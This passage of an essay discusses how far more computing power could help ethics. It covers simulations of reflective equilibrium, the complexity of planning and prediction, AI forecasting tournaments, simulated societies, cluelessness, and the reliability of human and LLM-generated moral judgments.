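About half of the runs, 13,621, ended in a full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 could have reached only one full equilibrium, while the rest could have reached several because of ties. In an example of a tie from Beisbart and colleagues, someone has five judgments, and two rival principles each imply three of them and contradict one. Neither principle is better, so the program picks one at random and then revises the judgments to suit it.

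Different starting points led to the same result much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of these pairs (27%).

Full agreement may be too much to ask, but two people can still be compatible, meaning that they could combine their commitments without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. This is progress, but it overstates how much people would move toward each other. The starting points were random, and anyone whose own judgments contradict each other counts as incompatible with everyone else, so some of the rise must come from people resolving contradictions in their own views. And 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible, since a theory that fits both people's judgments may be so untidy that each of them finds a neater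 one.

Agreement here also depends on the weights. Across five settings that Freivogel tried, the share of pairs that reached the same unique equilibrium ranged from 15% to 34%, and the share of compatible outcomes ranged from 23% to 57%. Both were highest when systematicity had the most weight. This makes sense because far fewer theories are systematic than unsystematic, so people who insist on systematicity have fewer theories to settle on.

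In another test, Freivogel started from every possible set of commitments, which for seven sentences means 2,186 sets, not counting the empty one. Across 30 sets of logical links, a median of 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and the median number of different equilibria was only 22. So the process rules out most combinations of moral claims.

But in all 30 cases, each of the seven sentences appeared in at least one equilibrium, and so did its negation. Freivogel doesn't think this is a serious problem, because people who discover that they have reached opposite conclusions can treat this as a reason to keep revising. That seems right, but the model doesn't include such discussions, so we can't learn from the simulations whether they would help. Having 22 equilibria instead of 2,186 is not much help to someone deciding whether to divert the trolley if the 22 include both answers.

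### One case at a time

Freivogel's simulated people survey all the possible theories at once, whereas real people adjust to new cases one at a time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled this process in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* and found that people who start with the same views tend to diverge.

In their model, a case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a rule consists of a central case and a tolerance. Suppose Anna and Ben are working out when it is all right to break a promise. They look at four features: whether the promise was minor, whether somebody pressured you into making it, whether keeping it would be costly, and whether the other person has time to make new plans. They both start with the rule that breaking a promise is all right in the case YYYN (yes, yes, yes, no) and in any case that differs from it in one feature.

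Now they consider NYYY, and both feel that breaking the promise would be all right. But NYYY differs from their central case, YYYN, in two features, so their rule forbids it. Anna changes her central case to NYYN, and Ben changes his to YYYY. Each has changed one feature, and both new rules permit breaking the promise in NYYY, but they give different verdicts on six of the 16 possible cases.

They could also have ignored the intuition, put the case aside for later, or changed the tolerance. Every clash between a rule and an intuition presents a choice like this, and early choices limit later ones. Philosophers call this path dependence, meaning that where you end up depends on the choices you make along the way as well as on your starting point.

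Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten people. When members started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule helped, but members still tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had intuitions about more cases, because each community then had more points at which members could split. They did well only under further conditions that are hard to imagine in a real community: they also had to have the same habits for resolving clashes, rank the features in the same order, have equally many intuitions and consider the cases in the same sequence.

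The model may exaggerate the problem. Its people never reconsider a case once they have settled it, so an early accident is permanent, whereas real philosophers often revisit old cases. The model also counts two rules as different equilibria even if they disagree about very little. Still, I don't see how revisiting cases would remove the forks altogether, since Anna and Ben can both look back at their choices and find nothing wrong with them.

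Talking to each other seems to help. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a follow-up by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which people announce their verdicts and treat other people's as precedents. The more connections there were between people, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle. Another suggestion comes from the philosopher Folke Tersman, who argues that you shouldn't start from judgments that equally capable people reject. That would remove some sources of disagreement, but Tersman accepts that it also leaves fewer judgments to work with, which makes it more likely that several theories fit them equally well. (Whether persistent disagreement would count against there being a moral truth is a separate question.)

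More computing power can work out where Anna's and Ben's choices each lead, but it can't make one right and the other wrong. A philosopher works through the cases in one order over a career, while a computer could start from the same judgments, work through the cases in thousands of different orders, and report which conclusions it reaches every time. If you would accept a conclusion whatever order you met the cases in, you have some reason to trust it more than one that depends on which thought experiment you happened to read first.

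### A hundred sentences

All these simulations are tiny. Even with only seven sentences, the example in Freivogel's dissertation has 1,163 possible theories and 2,186 possible sets of commitments, or 2,542,318 combinations. The two-step process takes much less computation because it searches the theories and the commitments separately, but it still has to go through each list in full.

Serious philosophy needs more than seven sentences. Freivogel mentions a book by Tanja Rechnitzer that applies reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle (a rule about taking care when the risks are uncertain). That application easily involves more than a hundred elements. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or have no view, so a hundred sentences allow 3¹⁰⁰ positions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that checked a billion positions a second would need more than 10³¹ years. With a thousand times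 as much computing power, it could handle only about six more sentences in the same time.

The task may still be feasible despite numbers this large, because the shortcuts that worked for Arrow's theorem may work here too. However, finding the best-scoring combination is usually harder than finding out whether anything meets a list of conditions.

The other option is for a program to adjust a position one sentence at a time. With a hundred sentences, it would compare about 200 possible changes at each step instead of 10⁴⁷ positions. This is also closer to what people do, and Brun and colleagues report that Richard Lohse has used a piecemeal version of the model to study how citizens with different moral outlooks could come to share a conception of justice. But nobody can confirm that the result is the best one available, and since a full equilibrium has to be the best, we might reach one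 without knowing it.

More computing power would help a piecemeal search by letting it start again from many places and keep the best result. That result may be good enough for practical purposes. A view that a million searches have failed to improve on is probably better than anything a philosopher could work out by hand, at least by the standards built into Z.

### Starting from a mistake

A much older complaint is that the method is too conservative. If you start with prejudices and only adjust them to fit each other, you may just end up with more consistent prejudices. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who objected in 1985 that the method seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

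Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave the famous example of the gambler's fallacy, the common mistake of thinking that black is due after a run of reds on the roulette wheel. Suppose someone adopts a principle that permits this inference, and the principle fits all their judgments about gambling. They are then in equilibrium, so the method seems to imply that they are justified.

Beisbart and Brun reply that we shouldn't expect any method of justification to turn bad starting judgments into good conclusions, but that this one can correct more mistakes than its critics think. In a wide equilibrium, your views about roulette also have to fit your background theories. Anyone with good reason to accept probability theory will find that the gambler's fallacy conflicts with it. Systematicity can also count against a judgment that contradicts nothing else but doesn't fit into any decent theory.

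They also argue that some loyalty to the starting judgments is necessary, because otherwise you could pick any theory and adopt whatever it implied. In the trolley example, if faithfulness has no weight, each of the four sentences and their negations gets a perfect score when combined with its own implications. One of these eight theories is that the judge may frame an innocent person.

Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tests whether the model is too conservative by comparing it with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds a minimal set of principles behind the starting judgments and adopts exactly what they imply. The other keeps the starting judgments if they are consistent, and otherwise gives up one at random. Across 11,250 setups, the model with one choice of weights moved further from its starting point than the first procedure and removed more inconsistencies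 than the second. With another choice, it did worse than both. So whether the method is too conservative depends on how it is set up. The choices that worked well gave a lot of weight to account and systematicity.

This answers Brandt only in part. The test shows that the model can move a long way from where it started, but not that it moves in the right direction. The sentences in the simulations have no content, so there is no fact about whether giving one up corrects an error or creates one. In the trolley example, the program gives up Switch, which many people feel sure about. You could call that overcoming a prejudice or losing a good judgment for the sake of a neat theory, and Z would be the same either way.

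It is even harder to correct a mistake that is already coherent. Suppose someone starts with only two judgments, that the judge may frame an innocent person and that Principle is false, which follows from the first. If the theory is the first judgment, all three measures equal 1. Freivogel proved that such a perfect combination has the highest possible score whatever the weights. The program therefore has nothing to improve, and a bigger computer would only confirm this faster.

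Changing this person's mind would take something new, such as another judgment, a fact or an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such people to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who can follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings. This comparison is a fair defence of the method, since no procedure works well on every input. But the quality of the result then depends heavily on where the starting judgments come from, and the model takes those as given.

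### Choosing an equilibrium

If a future computer could find every equilibrium open to you, it could show which judgments appear in all of them and which you could keep only by accepting a messier theory. It could also show how much the weights matter without trying every possible choice, because Beisbart and colleagues proved that if several choices of weights produce the same best combinations, every mixture of those choices does too.

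Philosophers would find this useful. When two people reach different equilibria, T. M. Scanlon advises them to look for where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. People can rarely reconstruct the steps that led to their own views, but a program could record them all. Anna and Ben could use that record to go straight to the case NYYY.

They would still have to decide who was right. Comparing the program's scores wouldn't settle that, because the scores depend on the weights, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set them. The right weights may be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be up to each person. You could try to choose the weights by reflective equilibrium too, using a pool of sentences about how much simplicity and loyalty to your old judgments should count. But you would have to choose some weights before you could run the program on that pool.

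When you reach an equilibrium, your justification might come from the final state alone, in which case it doesn't matter who does the work, or it might come partly from the process of thinking it through. Beisbart and colleagues treat the final state as what matters, but note that other views are possible.

Even if only the final state matters, a computer can't reach it for you, because your commitments are what you actually accept. If the program recommends giving up Switch, and you read the reasons and still think the bystander may divert the trolley, then you aren't in that equilibrium, however high its score. You might change your mind after a few weeks of thought, or you might decide that the program has found a good reason to reject Principle.

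## Working out the consequences of actions

In trolley cases we are told the outcomes (either five people die or one does), but in real decisions we have to predict them. A city that wants fewer people to die in heat waves has to list its options, predict the outcome of each, put a value on each outcome and compare the values. Consequentialists think this comparison settles what the city ought to do. Other people don't, but any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, as Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness*, so nearly everybody has to do some of this work.

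A faster computer helps with comparing the consequences of actions, and probably with predicting them. But prediction also requires data, and comparison requires a source of values.

### Choosing among combinations

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, separates comparing outcomes from predicting them by imagining an oracle that instantly reports how good the outcome of any action would be. Choosing a single action is then easy, because the computer queries the oracle once per action and keeps the best, so doubling the number of actions doubles the time. If outcomes have several kinds of value, such as pleasure and fairness, and these simply add up, the computer queries the oracle about each kind separately, which is still quick.

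Combinations of actions are much harder. Stenseke's example is a salad bar. You may love both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes and still find them disgusting together, so you can't make the best salad just by picking the best ingredients. Each extra ingredient doubles the number of possible salads, just as each extra moral claim doubled the number of positions. Thirty ingredients make about a billion salads, which would take you 34 years to imagine at one per second. Sixty would take about 37 years even at a billion per second. (The paper says 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

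The city has the same problem. Free buses to air-conditioned libraries do little good if the libraries close at five, and longer opening hours won't help frail people who can't get there. The order can matter too, since announcing the new hours before they start would send people to closed libraries. Ten measures can be combined in 1,023 ways, or nearly ten million if the order counts.

Choosing the best combination is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in all cases. Many planning tasks are PSPACE-complete, which probably makes them even harder. They are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

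The city can shorten the search by considering only single measures and pairs, which leaves 465 plans to compare if there are 30 measures. It would discover that buses and longer hours work better together, but it would miss a plan that also needs more librarians. Or the city could sort the measures into six groups of five that don't affect each other. Each group has 31 combinations, so the city has 186 to check instead of a billion, and it still finds the best plan. This works only if the groups are independent, and the city can't tell whether they are without knowing something about buses and libraries.

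### Causes and hidden facts

Without an oracle, the computer has to work out what each action would lead to. A common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each item has a probability that depends on its direct causes. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley. Its eight yes-or-no items include whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether at least two operators are working, whether they are stressed, and whether anyone pulls the lever. A full table of the probability of every combination would need 255 numbers. The network needs only 22, because each item depends directly on at most three others.

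You can then ask, for example, how likely the trolley is to hit someone on a public holiday. When the causes form a simple chain, a computer can calculate the probability quickly, even if the chain is long. When the causes are heavily interconnected, calculating the exact probability is NP-hard, and so is finding an approximation guaranteed to be close.

One fast method gives good approximations, provided that no probability in the network is very close to zero. This condition is a problem for ethics, because some events that matter enormously, such as dam failures and new pandemics, are improbable in any given year. Allowing only networks with few tangles also saves time, but it loses accuracy wherever the real causes are tangled, as they are in most economies.

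The city also has to act over many days with incomplete information. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The program assigns a probability to each state the world might be in, updates these probabilities after each observation, and looks for the best action after every possible history of actions and observations. Sometimes the best action is to gather information, such as by sending staff to find out who lives alone instead of delivering water to the addresses already on file.

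If the number of steps is fixed, this problem is PSPACE-complete. If there is no end date, it is undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however much compute it has. Planners get around this by setting an end date, treating similar situations as identical or giving later outcomes less weight. Each of these simplifications can hide something important, such as a slow effect that appears only after the end date.

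Some problems of this kind are too hard even to approximate reliably. Stenseke imagines a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. Finding the best schedule for the babysitters is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. In the general version, determining whether any schedule would achieve anything at all is also that hard, which rules out a guaranteed approximation. The problem gets easier if the limit on babysitters has to hold only on average, but then the plan may require more babysitters on some days than the kindergarten employs.

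Stenseke cites a result that checking a plan against duties about the acts themselves takes time proportional to the size of the problem, whereas checking whether it is right by utilitarian standards is PSPACE-complete, and so probably much harder. But checking a plan against a rule like "do not harm others" is that quick only if one already knows which acts cause harm, and finding that out requires predicting consequences.

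Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right, but the city only needs a better plan than its committee would have come up with. The results also describe the worst cases, and people still use Bayesian networks for medical diagnosis. A thousand times more compute would probably improve the city's plan, though it would never let the city prove that no better plan exists.

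### Looking further ahead

Some systems are chaotic, which means that a small error in describing the present grows exponentially. If the error at the start is δ and it grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is about δ × e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size you can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time gives a formula that appears in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016):

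T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, making δ ten times smaller always adds the same amount of time, about 2.3/λ. Suppose errors double every day. If the starting error is a thousandth of what you can tolerate, you can see about 10 days ahead. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends that to 20 days, and a million times more precisely to 30. To see a year ahead, you would need measurements accurate to more than a hundred decimal places.

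Shrinking δ takes more and better instruments, not just more computing power. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* explains that the formula is only a first approximation for systems like the weather. Errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large ones, so each further gain in precision may extend the forecast by less than the one before.

Weather forecasters have studied these limits closely. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, report an estimate that starting errors ten times smaller than today's would allow useful forecasts for about 15 days in the middle latitudes. They then tried to exceed this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the description of the initial weather to make the forecast better match what happened next.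 This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

The researchers could adjust the starting points this way only because they already knew what weather followed. When they fed the adjusted starting points into a different weather model, the error fell by at most 21%. Many of the adjustments were therefore probably making up for GraphCast's own mistakes. The experiment shows that good starting points exist, but nobody knows how to find them in advance.

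It may not even show that the two-week limit on real weather is wrong. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny disturbances that is supposed to cause the limit. They think this is because the training data leave out small, fast events, so the models learn how such events usually affect the large ones but not how quickly the errors spread. Adding detail made the forecasts worse. One AI model gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it moved forward a day at a time, but for only two days when a version of it moved forward an hour at a time.

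AI weather models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and use far less computation. One earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but the AI models learned from about 40. The estimate was far too high because it was based on requirements that forecasters didn't have to meet. Arguments that use a very large number to show that a moral calculation can't be done could be wrong for the same reason.

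According to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), researchers have also found that economic and social systems are sensitive to small changes. But moral decisions often depend on averages, which are easier to predict than individual events. A city with good records from past summers can estimate how many residents will collapse in next summer's heat, even though nobody can tell which ones.

### How good AI forecasters are

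The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in one such test in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question. AI forecasters have improved greatly since then.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI bots competes against ten professional human forecasters, whose answers the bots can't see. A negative score means the humans did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score as −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

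Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically level with them by July 2026. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters do better in teams and update their forecasts as news comes in.

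The firm has an obvious interest in the answer, but these points and its worry about copying are fair. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters can see a recent market price or crowd forecast for each. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none demonstrably did better after allowing for the number of entries tested. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price unchanged.

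The Metaculus result is more convincing because the humans and the AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. The best AI systems now seem to predict events a few months away about as well as the best people. That is a big gain for ethics, because almost anyone facing a moral decision can consult an AI system, whereas very few can consult ten professional forecasters.

Running more forecasters at once doesn't always help. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best bots alone.

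We know much less about longer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, but learning this took three years. Testing an AI system on past events might be faster, but the system may already have read the answers, so *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of parity between AI and human forecasters that rest on such tests. With enough compute, researchers could train models only on text from before a certain date and ask them what came next, which would be a better test if no later text slipped in.

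Moral decisions also require forecasts of what would happen under each option. A forecasting tournament might ask how many people will die in next summer's heat, but a city deciding whether to keep its libraries open needs to know how many will die if it does and how many will die if it doesn't. It will only see the death toll for the option it chooses.

### Societies of simulated people

Researchers can compare both futures by simulating them. They write descriptions of people, have a language model play each one, and let these agents talk, work and move around in an artificial town. They run the simulation once with a policy and once without it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, a platform researchers have used to study polarization, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and hurricanes. In a simulation, researchers can repeatedly test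 events that would be unethical to cause in a real town, such as hurricanes.

With more computing power, these simulations can be larger. *ABSClaw* (2026) mentions a system with more than a billion agents, which saves computing power by using smaller models to imitate larger ones. It also lists validation, or checking the simulation against reality, as a persistent challenge.

Simulating more agents doesn't solve that problem. Suppose 40% of real people would use the libraries on a hot day, but the language model makes its agents a little too sensible, so that each has a 45% chance of going. With a thousand agents, chance typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points. With a billion, chance moves it by less than 0.002 points, but the result is still about five points too high.

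So far there is little evidence that simulated societies can predict how a new policy would affect a real society. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends using them to generate hypotheses and pre-test experiments, not to replace field trials. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which tests possible causes of social outcomes by adding them to a simulated world as written rules, warns that its results are not direct evidence about the people the agents represent.

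Ordinary accuracy tests don't help much either. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that you can't score a simulation on policies that nobody adopted. You can partly address this by trying a policy in randomly chosen places and checking whether the simulation predicts how their results differ from those elsewhere. If it did so for fifty past policies whose results it had no access to, it would be reasonable to trust it somewhat on the fifty-first. But somebody would have to run those fifty trials in the real world, and some social trials take years.

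### Cluelessness

So far the city has considered only next summer. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that looking only at the near future leaves out most of what matters, because our actions have consequences for as long as the world lasts and we can't foresee most of them.

Greaves explains why even small acts have large effects. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people, who delay others in turn. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive. You are then partly responsible for everything that child and its descendants do.

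Greaves argues that these effects don't cancel out, just as a long series of coin flips rarely gives exactly as many heads as tails. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, their total will typically be about 80 units from zero, and with a million effects it will be about 800. The benefit to the old lady is tiny by comparison, so we can never be much more than 50% confident that helping her makes history go better.

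But this needn't stop you from helping her. Helping might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might not helping, and you have no more reason to expect it in one case than in the other. The unknown effects therefore add nothing to the *expected* value of helping (the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability), which leaves only the benefit you can foresee.

Lenman objected that this depends on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities are equally likely if you have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, the chance that it is red could be one half, because it is either red or not, or one in ten, because you can think of ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks a restricted version must be right, since doctors and scientists rely on something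 like it whenever they interpret a medical trial. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* makes the weaker reply that you can keep your estimate until somebody gives you a reason to change it. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that Lenman's problem is no worse for consequentialists than scepticism about knowledge is for people who believe in an external world.

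These replies seem good enough for the old lady. Greaves thinks other cases are harder, and gives the example of a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The charity saves children's lives, which also changes how many people there will be in later generations. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. The arguments are quite different from each other, so you can't treat them as two sides of a coin. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.)

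Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. Say that the direct benefit of a donation is 1, and that its effects through population are either +10 or −10. If the chance that they are good is p, the expected value of donating is

1 + 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 9

The expected value of donating is positive if p is above 0.45. If you can only conclude from the arguments that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. Greaves considers several rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits any option that is best for at least one reasonable value of p, so you may donate or not. A strict rule permits only options that are best for every such value, so it forbids both and doesn't help you choose. A sceptic would tell you to act on your best guess for p.

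Research could help by narrowing the range. If better demographic models showed that p must be between 0.47 and 0.55, donating would be the better choice at every value in that range. Some of this research is empirical, such as finding out how birth rates respond when fewer children die. More compute would help to analyse the data, but somebody has to collect them, and birth rates take decades to respond. Even a perfect population forecast wouldn't settle whether a larger population is better.

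### Weighing the outcomes

Suppose the city has perfect forecasts for two plans. The first has an 80% chance of saving 400 lives and a 20% chance of causing 200 deaths. The second is certain to save 200 lives. The first plan saves 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 200 = 280 lives on average, so the city would choose it if it compared averages, but would choose the second if it compared worst cases. Stenseke notes that rules like these take about the same amount of computation but can still make a significant moral difference. A faster computer would apply either rule sooner, but the city would still have to choose between them.

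The city also has to decide how much the future counts. Planning programs often multiply the value of an outcome by a fixed factor for each year of delay. With a factor of 0.99, saving 100 lives a century from now counts as much as saving about 37 today. With a factor of 0.97, it counts as much as saving about five. A lower factor makes planning easier, because distant years add little to the total and the program can leave them out. An engineer who chose 0.97 for that reason alone would also be deciding how much weight the city gives to people who haven't been born yet.

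A computer can at least show which of these choices matter. If the same plan is best under every factor from 0.97 to 1 and under both attitudes to risk, the city can go ahead without settling the argument. If not, the program can show where the best plan changes, and the city will have to find out what people think about risk and future generations.

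## Collecting people's moral judgments

The city could ask its residents whether saving a life a century from now should count as much as saving one today. It wants to know what they think because it governs them and their views bear on what it may do. A philosopher might ask them the same question to get evidence about morality. If nearly everybody judges that it's wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others, that counts against any theory that requires pushing him, much as an observation counts against a theory in physics.

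If a council asked residents for their moral judgments and every resident replied, it would know what they say they think. But a philosopher who wants to know what is right would learn something from the replies only if the residents' judgments respond to what matters morally, and more replies wouldn't remove a bias that everyone shares.

Philosophers traditionally collected intuitions by inventing a case and asking themselves and a few colleagues about it. Psychologists and some philosophers now survey hundreds of people about such cases. The largest exercise of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports that the site gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries. The scenarios vary nine factors: the victims' age,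 sex, social status, fitness, number and species, whether they are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve.

For each factor, researchers calculate how much changing it alters the chance that people spare a group, averaged over everything else in the scenario. If visitors spared a group 60% of the time when it was young and 40% when it was elderly, the effect of youth would be 0.2. Nine such numbers summarise the average visitor's preferences.

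With 40 million independent answers to a yes-or-no question, chance would typically move the result by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The remaining errors do not depend on the number of answers. People chose whether to visit the website, and most visitors live in Western countries. Visitors also tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status. That is useful to know about people, but few ethicists would take it as evidence that an executive's life matters more than a homeless person's.

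### Order and wording

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that people's moral intuitions depend on which case they read first, and that the effect is about as large in professional philosophers as in other people. If intuitions are evidence about morality, they shouldn't depend on the order of the cases.

The two researchers then tried to make the effect go away in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. One question concerned a disease that will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A saves 200 of them for certain. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", although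 saving 200 out of 800 is the same as letting 600 die. A question about a nuclear accident gave similar results, so the figures here combine the two. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble in the "saved" version and 79% in the "die" version, compared with 43% and 83% of the other participants.

Participants also rated the two familiar trolley cases, diverting the trolley and pushing someone into its path. The share who rated the two acts as equally good or bad was 24% when diverting came first and 45% when pushing came first. Professors who specialise in ethics were no less affected by the order than other participants.

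Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took up to twice as long to answer, but the effects were no smaller. A minute or so isn't much reflection by the standards of philosophy, and someone who spends years on a book about the trolley problem may well do better. But philosophers who reported expertise on these cases, or a stable opinion about them before the experiment, showed no sign of being less affected.

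The psychologist David Mandel has defended people who change their answer with the wording. They may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make switching rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then matter just as much in the second question participants see, but answers to that question moved closer to an even split. Experts on framing would also know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

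The evidence for order effects is weaker for moral principles than for judgments about cases. The 2012 experiment also tested the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Philosophers' support for it was 62% or 46%, depending on the order of the earlier cases. In the later experiment it was 59% or 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed the order effects on cases.

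This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve ethics by collecting more intuitions. Suppose a million philosophers answered the disease question, half of them in each version. Just over half would choose the gamble, and we would know the figure to several decimal places. But the figure would change if more of them had read one version than the other.

A language model can also write a hundred versions of a case in a few minutes. Researchers can then assign the versions to people at random and look for judgments that stay the same in nearly all of them. Those judgments would be better starting points for reflective equilibrium than a philosopher's first reaction to the case. People still have to read the hundred versions, so it would be convenient if a model could do that too.

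### Asking a model instead

A synthetic respondent is an AI model asked to answer a survey question as a person would. Synthetic respondents are appealing because they might complete in minutes a survey that otherwise takes months and costs thousands of dollars.

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues did much to promote the idea in 2023 with *Can AI language models replace human participants?*. They took moral scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from a car. They showed GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 16 of the scenarios with people's ratings and had it rate the other 464. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages, where 1 would mean the two rise and fall in perfect step.

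Dillion and colleagues cautioned that GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did and failed to condemn coaches who root for the opposing team. They also warned that models represent Western English speakers best. Perhaps most important, they wrote that any one model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to give the most typical opinion instead of the range of opinions.

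Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, repeated 14 well-known studies with GPT-3.5 in place of people. They couldn't analyse six of them because GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer in every run, even to questions about politics or moral philosophy. Three of the other eight gave results like the originals. GPT-3.5's self-reported politics were conservative in 99.6% of runs, but liberal in 99.3% when the answer options were in reverse order.

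One way to get more variety is to tell the model much more about each person. In 2024 a different team, led by Joon Sung Park, interviewed about 1,000 people in depth and built an AI agent from each interview. The researchers then compared the agents' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with those of the real people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that the agents were 85% as accurate as the people themselves were at reproducing their own answers. This score adjusts for the fact that people don't give the same answers every time. If you repeat 80% of your answers two weeks later, and your agent matches 68% of your answers, it scores 0.68/0.80 = 85%.

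That is impressive, but it doesn't mean the agent captures what is distinctive about you. If nine people in ten give the same answer to a question, an agent that always gives that answer is right 90% of the time but can't identify the tenth person. Correlations across people are a better test. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 19 studies of "digital twins", models given detailed information about particular individuals. The correlation between twin and person averaged only about 0.2.

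### New cases, minorities and motives

A correlation of 0.95 with published ratings might mean that a model judges as people do, or that it has read a lot of text about similar cases. To find out which, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the scenarios and changed a word or two so that the meaning changed a great deal. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". They then collected ratings from 374 people and four models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). These are three of the pairs:

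| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Setting traps for stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps for rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

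The correlation between the models' judgments and people's fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original wordings to 0.46–0.64 on the new ones. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses in psychology experiments, did no better than the model they had started with.

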